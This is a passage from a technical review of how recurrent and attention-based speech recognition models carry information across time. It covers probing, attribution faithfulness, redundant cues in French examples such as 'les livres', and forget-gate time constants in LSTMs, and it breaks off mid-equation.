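# Temporal dependence in recurrent and attention-based speech models: what is measured and what the model uses

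## How speech models carry information from one moment to another

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into text. Present-day recognisers are neural networks that take in a sequence of short slices of sound and output a sequence of labels, which may be speech sounds, letters or words. The right label for one moment often depends on another moment. In French, *livre* (book) and *livres* (books) sound the same, so a recogniser cannot determine the noun's spelling from its sound alone. In *Elle a perdu les livres* ("She lost the books"), only the article, *les* instead of *le*, makes the plural audible. Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, collected a thousand recordings with this kind of ambiguity to study how speech models handle it.

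When a speech recogniser correctly transcribes the French phrase *les livres*, it may write the silent final *s* of *livres* because of the sound of *les*, because it has already written the letters of *les*, or because it tends to write that noun in the plural. The output is the same in each case, so finding out which moments of sound decided a word requires looking inside the network or altering its input. Both methods require some knowledge of how sound enters the network and how information about it can pass from one time step to another.

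### Frames, phones and error rates

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. Most recognisers work on a processed version of this list. *A Review of Deep Learning Techniques for Speech Processing* (Mehrish, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps. Software cuts the signal into short overlapping frames and computes the power at each frequency within each frame. It then pools the frequencies into bands that are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, roughly as human hearing does, and takes logarithms. Each frame becomes a column of numbers, and the columns side by side form a mel-spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis and frequency along the other. A further transform reduces each column to a dozen or so values, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs).

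The Google system in *Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (Sak, Senior and Beaufays, 2014) used a typical setting. It computed a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds, with 40 values in each. Neighbouring frames at this setting share 15 milliseconds of sound, so deleting a single frame removes very little of the signal.

Phones are the individual sounds of speech. (A phoneme is strictly a class of sounds that a language treats as one, but recognition papers use the two words almost interchangeably.) The word *knife* has five letters but three phones, which Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023) write as "n ay f" in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*. Each phone occupies a stretch of frames. The silent *k* occupies none, which is one reason aligning letters with sound is less clear-cut than aligning phones.

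Researchers mostly use forced alignment to determine which frames belong to which phone or word. A program takes a recording and its transcript and estimates where each unit begins and ends. In the French recordings of Mohebbi and colleagues, the average aligned word lasted 369 milliseconds, or 19 frames of the model's encoder. Sak and colleagues took their frame labels from an earlier neural network, and Tang and Glass (2018), in *On Training Recurrent Networks with Truncated Backpropagation Through Time in Speech Recognition*, took theirs from hidden Markov models, an older statistical method that treats speech as a chain of unobserved states. Because the boundaries are estimates, a claim that a model drew on one word and not its neighbour is only as precise as the estimated boundary between them.

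Three error rates recur in this literature. The frame error rate is the percentage of frames that receive the wrong label. The phone error rate ignores timing and compares whole sequences. Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gives the standard definition:

$$\text{phone error rate} = 100 \times \frac{\sum \text{edit distance(output, target)}}{\sum \text{length(target)}}$$

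The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The word error rate is the same quantity computed over words instead of phones.

These rates can differ widely for the same mistake. If a recogniser mistakes *les* for *le* and transcribes *Elle a perdu les livres* as *Elle a perdu le livre*, about one phone in fourteen is wrong (7%), but two words in five are (40%). The rates also differ in real systems. The best network that Tang and Glass trained on newspaper text read aloud mislabelled 28.6% of frames on a test set where its word error rate was 11.7%. Its frame labels were parts of phones, a finer distinction than any transcript needs. An increase in frame errors when context is removed therefore does not show that any word would change.

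### Recurrent networks: the past in a fixed-size state

A recurrent network goes through the frames in order. At each step it combines the current frame $x_t$ with the hidden state $h_{t-1}$ from the step before:

$$h_t = \sigma(Ux_t + Vh_{t-1})$$

The matrices $U$ and $V$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps each value into the range 0 to 1. Networks this simple are hard to train over long spans because the error signal that adjusts the weights shrinks or grows sharply as it passes back through many steps. Sak and colleagues put the practical limit at 5 to 10 steps, or at most a tenth of a second at their frame rate.

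The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a second vector, the cell $c_t$, and gates that regulate it. In the version that Tang and Glass used:

$$i_t = \sigma(U_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1}) \qquad f_t = \sigma(U_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1}) \qquad o_t = \sigma(U_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1})$$

$$g_t = \tanh(U_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1})$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. The candidate $g_t$ is computed from the current frame and the previous hidden state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the cell, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell passes into the hidden state. Some versions, including the one Sak's group built, also feed the cell directly into the gates through peephole connections.

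Starting from an empty cell and substituting the cell equation into itself gives a sum over all the frames so far:

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \left( \prod_{j=k+1}^{t} f_j \right) \odot i_k \odot g_k$$

The cell at step $t$ still contains what was added at step $k$, multiplied by every forget gate in between. With a forget gate of 0.9 throughout, 12% is left after 20 steps (200 milliseconds at the usual rate). With 0.99, 82% is left. The product of forget gates measures only this direct path. The hidden state from step $k$ also feeds the gates and candidates of the next step, and through them every later step, so an old sound can also affect the cell by changing what the network lets in afterwards.

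Each layer of an LSTM passes two vectors of fixed size, $c$ and $h$, from one step to the next. The LSTMs of Tang and Glass had three layers of 512 units, so 3,072 numbers carried everything that the network retained of the past, whether the past was one second or one minute. A memory of fixed size can still summarize an input of any length. In Tang and Glass's example, a single number holds the sum of all inputs so far, which can't be computed from any fixed window of recent inputs. Only experiments can show whether a trained speech network does anything similar.

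An ordinary LSTM has no access to later sound, which is a real handicap, since the next phone colours the present one. Sak and colleagues got round this by delaying the label by five frames. A bidirectional network goes further and runs a second chain from the end of the recording to the beginning:

$$\overrightarrow{h}_t = \mathcal{H}(x_t, \overrightarrow{h}_{t-1}) \qquad \overleftarrow{h}_t = \mathcal{H}(x_t, \overleftarrow{h}_{t+1}) \qquad y_t = \overrightarrow{W}\,\overrightarrow{h}_t + \overleftarrow{W}\,\overleftarrow{h}_t + b$$

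Here $\mathcal{H}$ stands for the whole LSTM update. Each output $y_t$ can now depend on the entire utterance. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the two designs on TIMIT, a small corpus of read American English with phone labels. With three layers and about 3.8 million weights each, the one-directional network had a phone error rate of 19.6% and the bidirectional one 18.6%. They ran each experiment only once, so we can't tell how much of the one-point difference is due to chance. The gap between LSTM cells and plain recurrent units at a similar size, 18.6% against 37.6%, is far too large to attribute to chance.

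### Attention: any frame in one step

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, proposed the Transformer, a network with no recurrence. Its self-attention layers compute three vectors from the vector $x_i$ of each time step, by multiplying it with three learned matrices:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q \qquad k_i = x_i W_K \qquad v_i = x_i W_V$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The layer takes the dot product of the query at step $i$ with the key at every step $j$, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

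$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The division by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the key, stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. If an utterance had three frames and the scaled scores were 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The layer then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. It does all of this several times in parallel, with separate matrices for each "head", and adds the result to what was there before:

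$$z_i = x_i + \sum_{h} \sum_{j} \alpha^{h}_{ij}\, v^{h}_j\, W^{h}_O$$

The $x_i$ at the front is the residual connection, which carries the vector of step $i$ past the attention layer unchanged, whatever the weights are. A small feed-forward network then processes each time step separately, with its own residual connection. In a standard Transformer layer, only the sum over $j$ moves information between time steps.

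The formula shows why an attention weight is an awkward measure of contribution. A weight of 0.67 multiplies a value vector that may be long or short, and the model then adds the weighted sum to $x_i$, which has no attention weight. From the second layer on, the vector at step $j$ mixes information from many steps, so a weight on step $j$ is not a weight on the sound at that moment. The number of weights is another difficulty, since a model with 12 layers of 8 heads computes about 24 million of them for ten seconds of speech, or 500 time steps at 20 milliseconds per frame.

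Cross-attention applies the same calculation between two sequences. The decoder, which writes the text piece by piece, supplies the queries, and the last layer of the encoder, which processes the sound, supplies the keys and values. Each piece of text therefore gets its own row of weights over the whole recording, and people often interpret these weights as an alignment between text and sound.

If a cue comes two seconds before the word it affects, a one-layer recurrent network running at 10 milliseconds per frame has to carry it through 200 updates, any of which may overwrite it. A self-attention layer can access the cue in one step. Vaswani and colleagues compared the longest path between two positions, which grows with sequence length in a recurrent layer but stays constant in a self-attention layer, and argued that short paths make distant dependencies easier to learn. However, attention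 takes a weighted average, which blurs together information from different positions. They tried to offset this by using several heads. The number of attention weights also grows with the square of the sequence length. Because the sum over $j$ doesn't depend on order, the designer has to add position information separately.

Recurrent and attention-based models can both make the whole recording available to every prediction. Their equations do not determine the effective context, which is how much of the recording noticeably changes the output.

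### From vectors to text

Once an encoder has turned $T$ frames into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$, something has to turn these into a shorter sequence of letters or phones. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) does it without a decoder. At every time step the network gives a probability to each label and to an extra "blank". To read off the text, the software merges repeated labels and then deletes the blanks. Prabhavalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the word *see* over ten steps: s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank. The blank in the middle keeps the two *e*'s apart. Many such strings $A$ spell the same text $C$, and CTC adds up their probabilities:

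$$P(C \mid X) = \sum_{A} \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid h_t)$$

CTC multiplies the label probabilities from each frame, and given the encoder's vectors, no frame's label depends on any other's. If an encoder-only CTC model, used without a separate language model, outputs the *s* of *livres* because of *les*, the encoder must have carried that information from one word to the other.

An encoder-decoder model gives each piece of text a probability that depends on the sound, through cross-attention, and on the text so far. Information can therefore also pass from one moment to another through the text. After writing *les*, the decoder can produce *livres* from the spelling of the article, without using its sound again. Changing the sound of *les* might still change the noun, but by changing the written article first. The transducer, an intermediate design, joins a CTC-style encoder to a separate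 network that runs over the earlier labels. Graves and colleagues found that this lowered their phone error rate from 18.6% to 18.3%, or to 17.7% when they trained the two parts separately beforehand.

### The models that researchers study

Most of the experiments on temporal dependence use a handful of published models.

Deep Speech 2 (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), built at Baidu, is the recurrent model. It passes a spectrogram through one to three convolutional layers, which combine each frame with its near neighbours, then through up to seven bidirectional recurrent layers, and outputs characters using CTC. The recurrent layers use either plain units or gated recurrent units, a simpler variant of the LSTM. In a model with one recurrent layer and about 38 million weights, switching from plain to gated units cut the word error rate from 14.4% to 10.5%, which the Baidu team called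 clear evidence of long-term dependencies in speech. That reading is generous, because gated units are also easier to train, and plain units did slightly better when the team scaled its models up on a fixed computing budget.

wav2vec 2.0 is a self-supervised speech model: it learns first from recordings without transcripts. Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, feed the raw waveform through seven convolutional layers, which produce one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. A Transformer of 12 or 24 layers follows. During training they hide about 49% of the time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds, and the model has to pick out the true content of each hidden step from among 100 decoys. They then fine-tune it on transcribed speech with CTC. Since a hidden stretch is nearly as long as an average word in the French recordings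 above, the model can only succeed in training by drawing on sound from elsewhere.

The wav2vec 2.0 model encodes position with a convolution that spans 128 time steps, or about two and a half seconds, just before the first Transformer layer. Information can therefore cross a good part of a sentence before any attention takes place, and a method that tracks only attention weights will miss this transfer.

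HuBERT has nearly the same architecture but a different training task. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sort the frames into 100 clusters by their MFCCs and train the model to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. They then cluster the trained model's internal vectors into 500 groups and train again on the new labels. Their main models count errors only on the hidden frames, which they say pushes the model to learn the long-range structure of speech as well as its sounds. Fine-tuning again uses CTC.

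Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Conformer*, combined attention with convolution, expecting convolution to handle local patterns and attention to handle distant ones. A Conformer block has a feed-forward module, a self-attention module, a convolution module and a second feed-forward module (*Multi-pass Training and Cross-information Fusion for Low-resource End-to-end Accented Speech Recognition*, 2023). Only the self-attention and convolution modules move information across time. Without an external language model, Conformer reached word error rates of 2.1% and 4.3% on the easier and harder test sets of LibriSpeech, a standard corpus of audiobooks. Conformer is an encoder and can be used with CTC, a transducer or an attention decoder.

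Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is the encoder-decoder among these models. As Mohebbi and colleagues describe it, the model cuts or pads every recording to 30 seconds, computes a mel-spectrogram, and passes it through two convolutional layers and a Transformer encoder; a Transformer decoder then generates the text. OpenAI trained it from the start on paired audio and text, for transcription in many languages, translation into English and a few other tasks. The encoder produces 1,500 vectors per recording, one for every 20 milliseconds, and for a short utterance most of these represent padding.

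The order of these models follows the field's move away from recurrence. In their 2023 survey, Prabhavalkar and colleagues report that the first end-to-end recognisers used LSTMs for both encoder and decoder. Transformer and Conformer encoders then became strong alternatives, partly because an LSTM must finish one frame before it starts the next and so makes poor use of parallel hardware. They also report that researchers working on transducers found that a small lookup table over the last few labels could replace a large LSTM on the output side. They conclude that most of a recogniser's power lies in its encoder.

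## What it means for a prediction to depend on an earlier moment

When a model can use the whole recording for every prediction, its spelling of *livres* in *Elle a perdu les livres* depends, in one sense, on everything in the file, including the silence before the speaker starts. Researchers who write that a model "depends on" earlier sound usually mean something narrower, and they don't all mean the same thing. They could be making at least four different claims about how the sound of *les* relates to the silent *s* that a recogniser writes at the end of *livres*.

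In one sense, a prediction depends on *les* if the model has access to it, meaning that some path leads from those frames to the output. The architecture determines this, so anyone can check it without running the model. Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) distinguish this context "by design" from the context a model uses in *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*. They warn that a better score from a model with a longer window does not show that the extra sound helped.

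Dependence can also be statistical, meaning that the model's state carries information about *les*. Someone who saw only the vector computed for *livres* could then guess better than chance whether the article was *le* or *les*. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, provide recent evidence of this for wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related model, WavLM. They took the vector from the middle frame of each phone. To find a direction for "the previous phone was voiced", they averaged the vectors of phones that followed a voiced sound and subtracted the average for phones that followed an unvoiced one. The directions for the previous, current and next phone were nearly at right angles, so one vector can hold the voicing of all three without mixing them up. These results don't show that any later part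 of the network uses those directions.

A third claim is that the state or the output is sensitive to *les*, meaning that some number inside the model or at its output changes if the sound of the article changes and the rest stays the same. The fourth is that the prediction uses *les*, meaning that it would be different if the information from the article changed, either alone or together with any redundant copies elsewhere in the recording. A model can be sensitive to a sound without using it, because a vector can change slightly without changing the label. When Meng and colleagues cut away the sound outside a window around each HuBERT frame, the phone labels stopped improving once the window reached 2 seconds, but the vectors kept changing until it reached 4 seconds.

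### Three small networks

Networks with two frames, each a single number, are enough to pull these claims apart.

In the first example, the frames $x_1$ and $x_2$ are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.9, and the network copies the second one, so its state and its output are both $x_2$. The information that the state $h$ shares with the first frame is

$$I(h; x_1) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 - 0.9^2) \approx 1.2 \text{ bits}$$

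The state carries 1.2 bits of information about the first frame, slightly more than the outcome of a fair coin toss, and a linear probe on the state would recover 81% of the frame's variance. Yet setting $x_1$ to any other value does not change the output. The state would carry the same 1.2 bits even if the network had never received the first frame, so a state can carry information about sound that the model has no access to.

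Some methods for scoring inputs also have this problem. Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs by revealing them one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one adds. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of handling the inputs not yet revealed. The observational method estimates them from the inputs already revealed, while the interventional method fills them in independently. If both frames in the example equal 1, the observational scores are 0.45 for the first frame and 0.55 for the second, and the interventional scores are 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they used health records of 25,535 people to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index received credit even though they had left it out of the model. The two kinds of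 score agree only when the inputs are independent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026), which the frames of a recording never are.

The second example removes the correlation. The frames are independent, the state stores both of them, and the readout gives the first a weight of zero:

$$h = (x_1, x_2) \qquad y = 0 \cdot x_1 + 1 \cdot x_2$$

A probe can read the first frame perfectly from a model's state, and changing that frame can change the state, without the output ever changing. In that case the output depends on the state and the state depends on the first frame, but the output does not depend on the first frame. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains this with a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and the ducking depended on the boulder, but without the boulder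 the hiker would have lived anyway.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a slightly richer example. A network receives three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$. One internal unit computes $i+j$, a second computes $i+j+k$, a third holds $k$, and the output depends only on the second. A probe recovers $i+j$ from the first unit without error, though that unit affects nothing else in the network. The output depends on all three digits, but not by the route the probe suggests. A claim that a model uses an earlier moment of sound therefore has to specify whether it concerns the sound itself or one particular internal copy of it.

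Networks trained on text can also encode information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties from models that could not have used them for their task. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes more mixed evidence. In one experiment, researchers erased properties such as parts of speech from a model's vectors and found that some properties a probe had easily recovered mattered little for performance. In an earlier experiment, researchers adjusted the vectors using the probe's gradients and concluded that probes can find features the model uses. A high probe score is therefore only a reason to test whether the model uses a property. A more recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still classes probing as correlational evidence, because a vector may contain information left over from earlier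 processing that no later step uses.

In the third example, the output is the larger of the two frames, $y = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and both equal 1. Blanking either frame (setting it to 0) leaves the output at 1, but blanking both lowers it to 0. Testing one frame at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a similar case, a network whose output grows with the sum of its inputs until it reaches 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is also zero, so neither removing one input nor changing it slightly reveals the dependence.

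In Mueller's version of this puzzle, two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have shattered it, so the shattering does not depend on either one alone, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* avoids this conclusion by defining $X$ as a cause of $Y$ if changing $X$ changes $Y$ under at least one setting of the other variables. By that standard, the first frame is a cause in the third example but not in the other two. However, the definition describes the network in general and may not show what a particular prediction depended on. Suppose the network answers "yes" when the maximum exceeds 0.5, and the frames are 0.2 and 1. The first frame is still a cause by the definition, but the "yes" came from the second frame, and blanking both frames would have the same effect as blanking the second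 alone.

Removing frames together can reveal a dependence that blanking one frame misses, and so can adding frames. With both frames at 0, setting the first to 1 raises the output to 1. If the network instead took the smaller of the two frames, blanking either would lower the output, but adding one to silence would do nothing. Mueller therefore recommends testing in both directions. He also notes that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous redundancy among the components of a large language model. Contributions there usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. Researchers had instead found backup components that take over once the main one is gone. Mueller's argument is about parts inside a network, but the sound entering a speech model can itself be redundant.

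### Why speech is full of redundant cues

Neighbouring frames would be alike even if they did not overlap, because a speaker's tongue and lips move gradually from one phone to the next. In a simple idealisation, each frame correlates at 0.9 with the one before and depends on earlier frames only through it. Frames five steps (50 milliseconds) apart then correlate at 0.59 and share about 0.3 bits of information. A network that copied only the current frame would have no memory, but its output would still share information with all of these earlier frames, in amounts that shrink smoothly with distance. Plotted against time, those amounts would look very much like a fading memory.

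The resemblance between neighbouring frames can also hide a model's use of a particular frame. Meng and colleagues consider removing single frames not very meaningful, because so much about a missing frame can be inferred from its neighbours. The speech around a longer gap also provides clues to what is missing. Choi and colleagues hid stretches of about 205 milliseconds from their three models and compared the vectors inside the gap with those computed from intact speech. In HuBERT and WavLM, the two became more similar with every layer, so the models were filling in part of what was missing. In wav2vec 2.0, the similarity peaked in a middle layer and then fell.

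Some redundant cues lie much further apart. In *Les livres sont rouges* ("The books are red"), both the article and the verb are audibly plural, where the singular would have *le* and *est*. A model that receives the whole sentence could use either one to predict the silent *s* of *livres*. If a researcher blanks the article and the model still writes the *s*, it may not have used the article at all, or it may have used the verb instead. Only blanking both can distinguish these explanations. Ten seconds of speech already gives 124,750 pairs of time steps, and there are too many larger combinations for any computer to test, so experimenters have to choose which ones to remove. Removing a continuous stretch deals with neighbours that duplicate each other, but an experimenter has to know French to think of removing the article and the verb together.

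Changing an input can create one that practically never occurs. In the first example, a second frame of 0 nearly always comes with a first frame between −0.9 and 0.9, so setting the first frame to 3 creates such a pair. This doesn't matter when the network is a known formula, but a trained network's response to the pair may reveal little about how it handles ordinary speech. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured this problem in a text model. They replaced important words with a marker for "unknown word" and counted the altered sentences to which the model assigned a lower probability than to 99% of the originals. The share was at least 97% for a general instruction-following version of the model and under 2% for a version fine-tuned on the task. The effect evidently depends on the model as well as the alteration,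 so researchers can't assume these figures hold for speech models.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a method produces a heat map that scores every moment of the recording, and the scores for the final *s* of *livres* peak over *les*. That looks right to anyone who knows French. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. The heat map would be just as plausible, but not faithful, if the model had made the noun plural by default rather than because of *les*.

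Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They also say tests should not rely on correct answers, since an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. They distrust tests of whether an explanation helps its users, and illustrate the problem with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

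Speech researchers can easily mistake plausibility for faithfulness. If attention peaks line up with the word boundaries from forced alignment, the match shows only that attention agrees with another program's estimate of where the words are. In the dispute over attention as explanation, *Staying True to Your Word* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2020) makes the same mistake by defining a faithful set of attention weights as one that falls mostly on words a human reader would judge relevant, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms. The paper makes a sounder point about recurrent networks, that attention over the states of a bidirectional LSTM weights mixtures of the whole sequence, just as attention in a Transformer's upper layers does.

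The usual test of a heat map is to erase what it marks as important. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when the marked parts are removed, and sufficiency measures how well the output holds up when only those parts remain. In the third example, a heat map that marks only the first frame fails on comprehensiveness, because removing that frame changes nothing, but passes on sufficiency, because keeping only that frame preserves the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg trace problems of this kind to an assumption behind heat maps that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is false when cues are redundant. They doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

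### The speech, the task and the trained model

Even a carefully worded claim about dependence can describe the wrong one of three things: the temporal structure of the recordings, the part of that structure needed to transcribe them, or the part a particular trained network relies on, which may differ from the part needed.

Dependence between frames is a property of speech itself, and measuring it takes recordings and a way to break the links between frames. *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?* (2010) describes experiments that break these links, using a hidden Markov model recogniser, which assumes that frames are independent of each other once their underlying states are known. On artificial speech generated to obey that assumption, the recogniser got only 0.2% of words wrong. The paper also describes a resampling method that sorts real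 frames into one urn per state and builds new utterances by drawing from the urns at random. This keeps the frames real but removes their detailed links to their neighbours, so comparing errors on these utterances with errors on the original recordings isolates the effect of those links.

A task requires distant context only if no possible system can do it accurately without that context. A single accurate model that never receives the context therefore proves that the task doesn't require it. A model's failure without the context proves less, since the model may have been too small or badly trained. Deep Speech 2 infers from its gated units that speech has long-term dependencies, and this inference has the same weakness. Sometimes the language gives a firmer answer than any experiment. In *Elle a perdu les livres*, a system that can't detect or infer the article has to guess between *livre*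 and *livres*, which sound the same.

Neither kind of evidence shows what a particular trained network does. With the correlated frames from the first example, one network could answer "yes" when the first frame is above zero, and another could answer "yes" when the second frame is above zero. The two networks would give the same answer 86% of the time. If either frame is good enough for the task, the data and the error rates don't show which frame a given network reads.

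Chen and colleagues describe the choice as being true to the model or true to the data, and argue that both have their place. A person refused a loan wants to know what the bank's model did, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in one fitted model when many others would fit as well. In the paper's simulation with 1,000 genes, 40 of which determined the response, the observational scores identified more of the 40 than the interventional scores did. Spreading credit over correlated inputs helped in that simulation, but it would be an error in a study of what a speech model uses.

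Researchers who retrain a network without some stretch of context also learn more about the task than about the original network, because the new network may learn to rely on another cue. To show that an existing model uses an earlier moment, they have to keep its weights fixed, replace the sound at that moment with sound the model could plausibly have encountered, and see whether the prediction changes. They have to test that moment both alone and together with any others that probably carry the same information.

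## What the gates and hidden states of recurrent models retain

An LSTM recogniser computes a forget gate for every cell at every frame, so a researcher can record the gates while the network runs and calculate how fast each cell loses its contents. This requires no altered recordings or retraining. However, the calculation leaves out each cell's connections to the rest of the network, which also affect how long the whole network retains information about a sound and whether that information affects the transcript.

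### Forget gates as time constants

If a cell's forget gate has the same value $f$ at every frame, a fraction $f^n$ of the old content is left after $n$ frames. Setting this to one half gives the half-life:

$$f^n = \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln f}$$

At 10 milliseconds per frame, a gate of 0.95 halves the content in about 13.5 frames (135 milliseconds), a gate of 0.99 in about 69 frames (0.69 seconds), and a gate of 0.999 in nearly 7 seconds. Close to 1, a difference in gate value too small to see on a plot can therefore separate a memory for one syllable from a memory for a whole sentence. Many papers quote the time constant $T = -1/\ln f$ instead of the half-life. This is the number of frames after which 37% of the content remains, which is 19.5 for a gate of 0.95 and 99.5 for a gate of 0.99.

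Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, state the formula's assumptions in their study of LSTMs that predict the next word of a text. They assume that the input is zero after a given moment and that the hidden state does not influence the forget gate or the candidate. The forget gate then depends only on its bias $b$, a learned constant inside the sigmoid, and the time constant is $T = 1/\ln(1 + e^{-b})$. Since a network processing real input never meets these conditions, they also estimate $T$ by averaging each unit's forget gate over test data and putting the mean into the formula.

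When a gate varies, its average overstates how much the cell retains. Suppose a gate is 1 for nineteen frames and 0 on the twentieth, as it might be if the cell reset at the end of every phone. The mean is 0.95, which gives a time constant of 19.5 frames and implies that 13% of the content survives for 40 frames, but each reset erases all of it. The average never understates retention, because the product of n gate values is never larger than their mean raised to the nth power.

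Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, gave a theoretical reason for reading gates as measures of time. They treat a plain recurrent network as a process in continuous time whose state moves towards a new target at a fixed rate, and work out what happens to the equations if the same input arrives more slowly. Slowing the input by a constant factor $\alpha$ multiplies the rate by $\alpha$. Back in discrete steps, the update becomes

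$$h_t = (1-\alpha)\, h_{t-1} + \alpha \tanh(U x_t + V h_{t-1} + b)$$

and the network forgets over roughly $1/\alpha$ steps. If the speed of the input varies, as when a speaker lingers on one vowel and hurries through the next, the constant $\alpha$ has to become a quantity $g_t$ that the network computes from what it has received so far. That quantity is a gate. In LSTM terms, $g_t$ corresponds to the input gate and $1 - g_t$ to the forget gate.

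They tested the argument with networks of 64 units that had to output the previous character of a random sequence in which each character appeared several times in a row. When every character had the same number of repeats, a network with one constant, learned rate per unit solved the task perfectly. When the number varied at random, only the gated network solved it perfectly. Plain recurrent networks did much worse than the gated ones even with moderate stretching.

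They also used the theory to set the gates' starting biases according to how far back the network was likely to need information. The usual starting bias of 1 gives a forget gate of 0.73 and a time constant of about three steps, which in speech would be 32 milliseconds. On an artificial task in which an LSTM had to add two marked numbers from a sequence of 750, the new biases made learning seven times faster. They hardly mattered on Wikipedia text, perhaps because predicting the next character depends mostly on the last few. A researcher should therefore check a trained recogniser's starting biases before concluding that speech required its long time constants.

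The calculation leaves out two of the three ways in which an old state can influence a new one. Livi (2025), in *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks*, derives all three for the network that Tallec and Ollivier arrived at, with a separate gate for each unit. Write $\phi_t$ for the candidate, $\Gamma_t$ for the diagonal matrix of gate values and $D_t$ for the slopes of the nonlinearity. A small change in the state at one step then affects the next state by

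$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = (I - \Gamma_t) + \Gamma_t D_t W + \mathrm{diag}(\phi_t - h_{t-1})\,\frac{\partial g_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The first term is the content that stays in place, and the time constant describes only this term. The second is the old state's effect on the new candidate through the recurrent weights $W$. The third arises because the gate also depends on the old state. The effect over many frames is the product of these matrices, one per frame, so influence can pass through any combination of the three routes.

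A time constant computed from a cell's forget gate can be far shorter than the time the network retains information. For example, two LSTM cells whose forget gates are always 0 retain nothing according to the formula, but they can pass two plus or minus signs back and forth indefinitely if each cell's candidate is computed from the other's output with a large enough weight. The time constant can also be longer than the time the network uses the information, because a cell may hold a value for seconds while its output gate is closed, or later layers may ignore its output.

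A slow cell holds something closer to a running average than a clear record of any one moment, even when the network uses its output. If the forget gate stays at 0.99 and the input gate weights every frame equally, the latest frame makes up 1% of the total weight in the cell and the frame from a second earlier about 0.4%.

Linear state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, allow an exact calculation of what each past input contributes to a layer's state. The simplest of them update the state by $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$, with fixed matrices $A$ and $B$, so an input from $n$ frames ago contributes $A^n B x_{t-n}$. No such formula holds for the whole model, because the steps between layers are nonlinear.

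### Layers with many time constants

A layer contains hundreds of units, and their time constants can differ by orders of magnitude. After 100 steps, a unit with a time constant of 100 still has 37% of its content, while one with a time constant of 3 has essentially none. The slowest few units determine how much the layer retains from the distant past, and an average time constant for the layer would hide them.

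Mahto and colleagues worked out which mixture a language model ought to have. They cite earlier measurements showing that the information two words of a text share falls as a power of the distance between them, which at long distances is a slower decline than any exponential. No single forget gate can reproduce this, but a population can:

$$(1+t)^{-d} = \int_0^\infty P(T)\, e^{-t/T}\, dT$$

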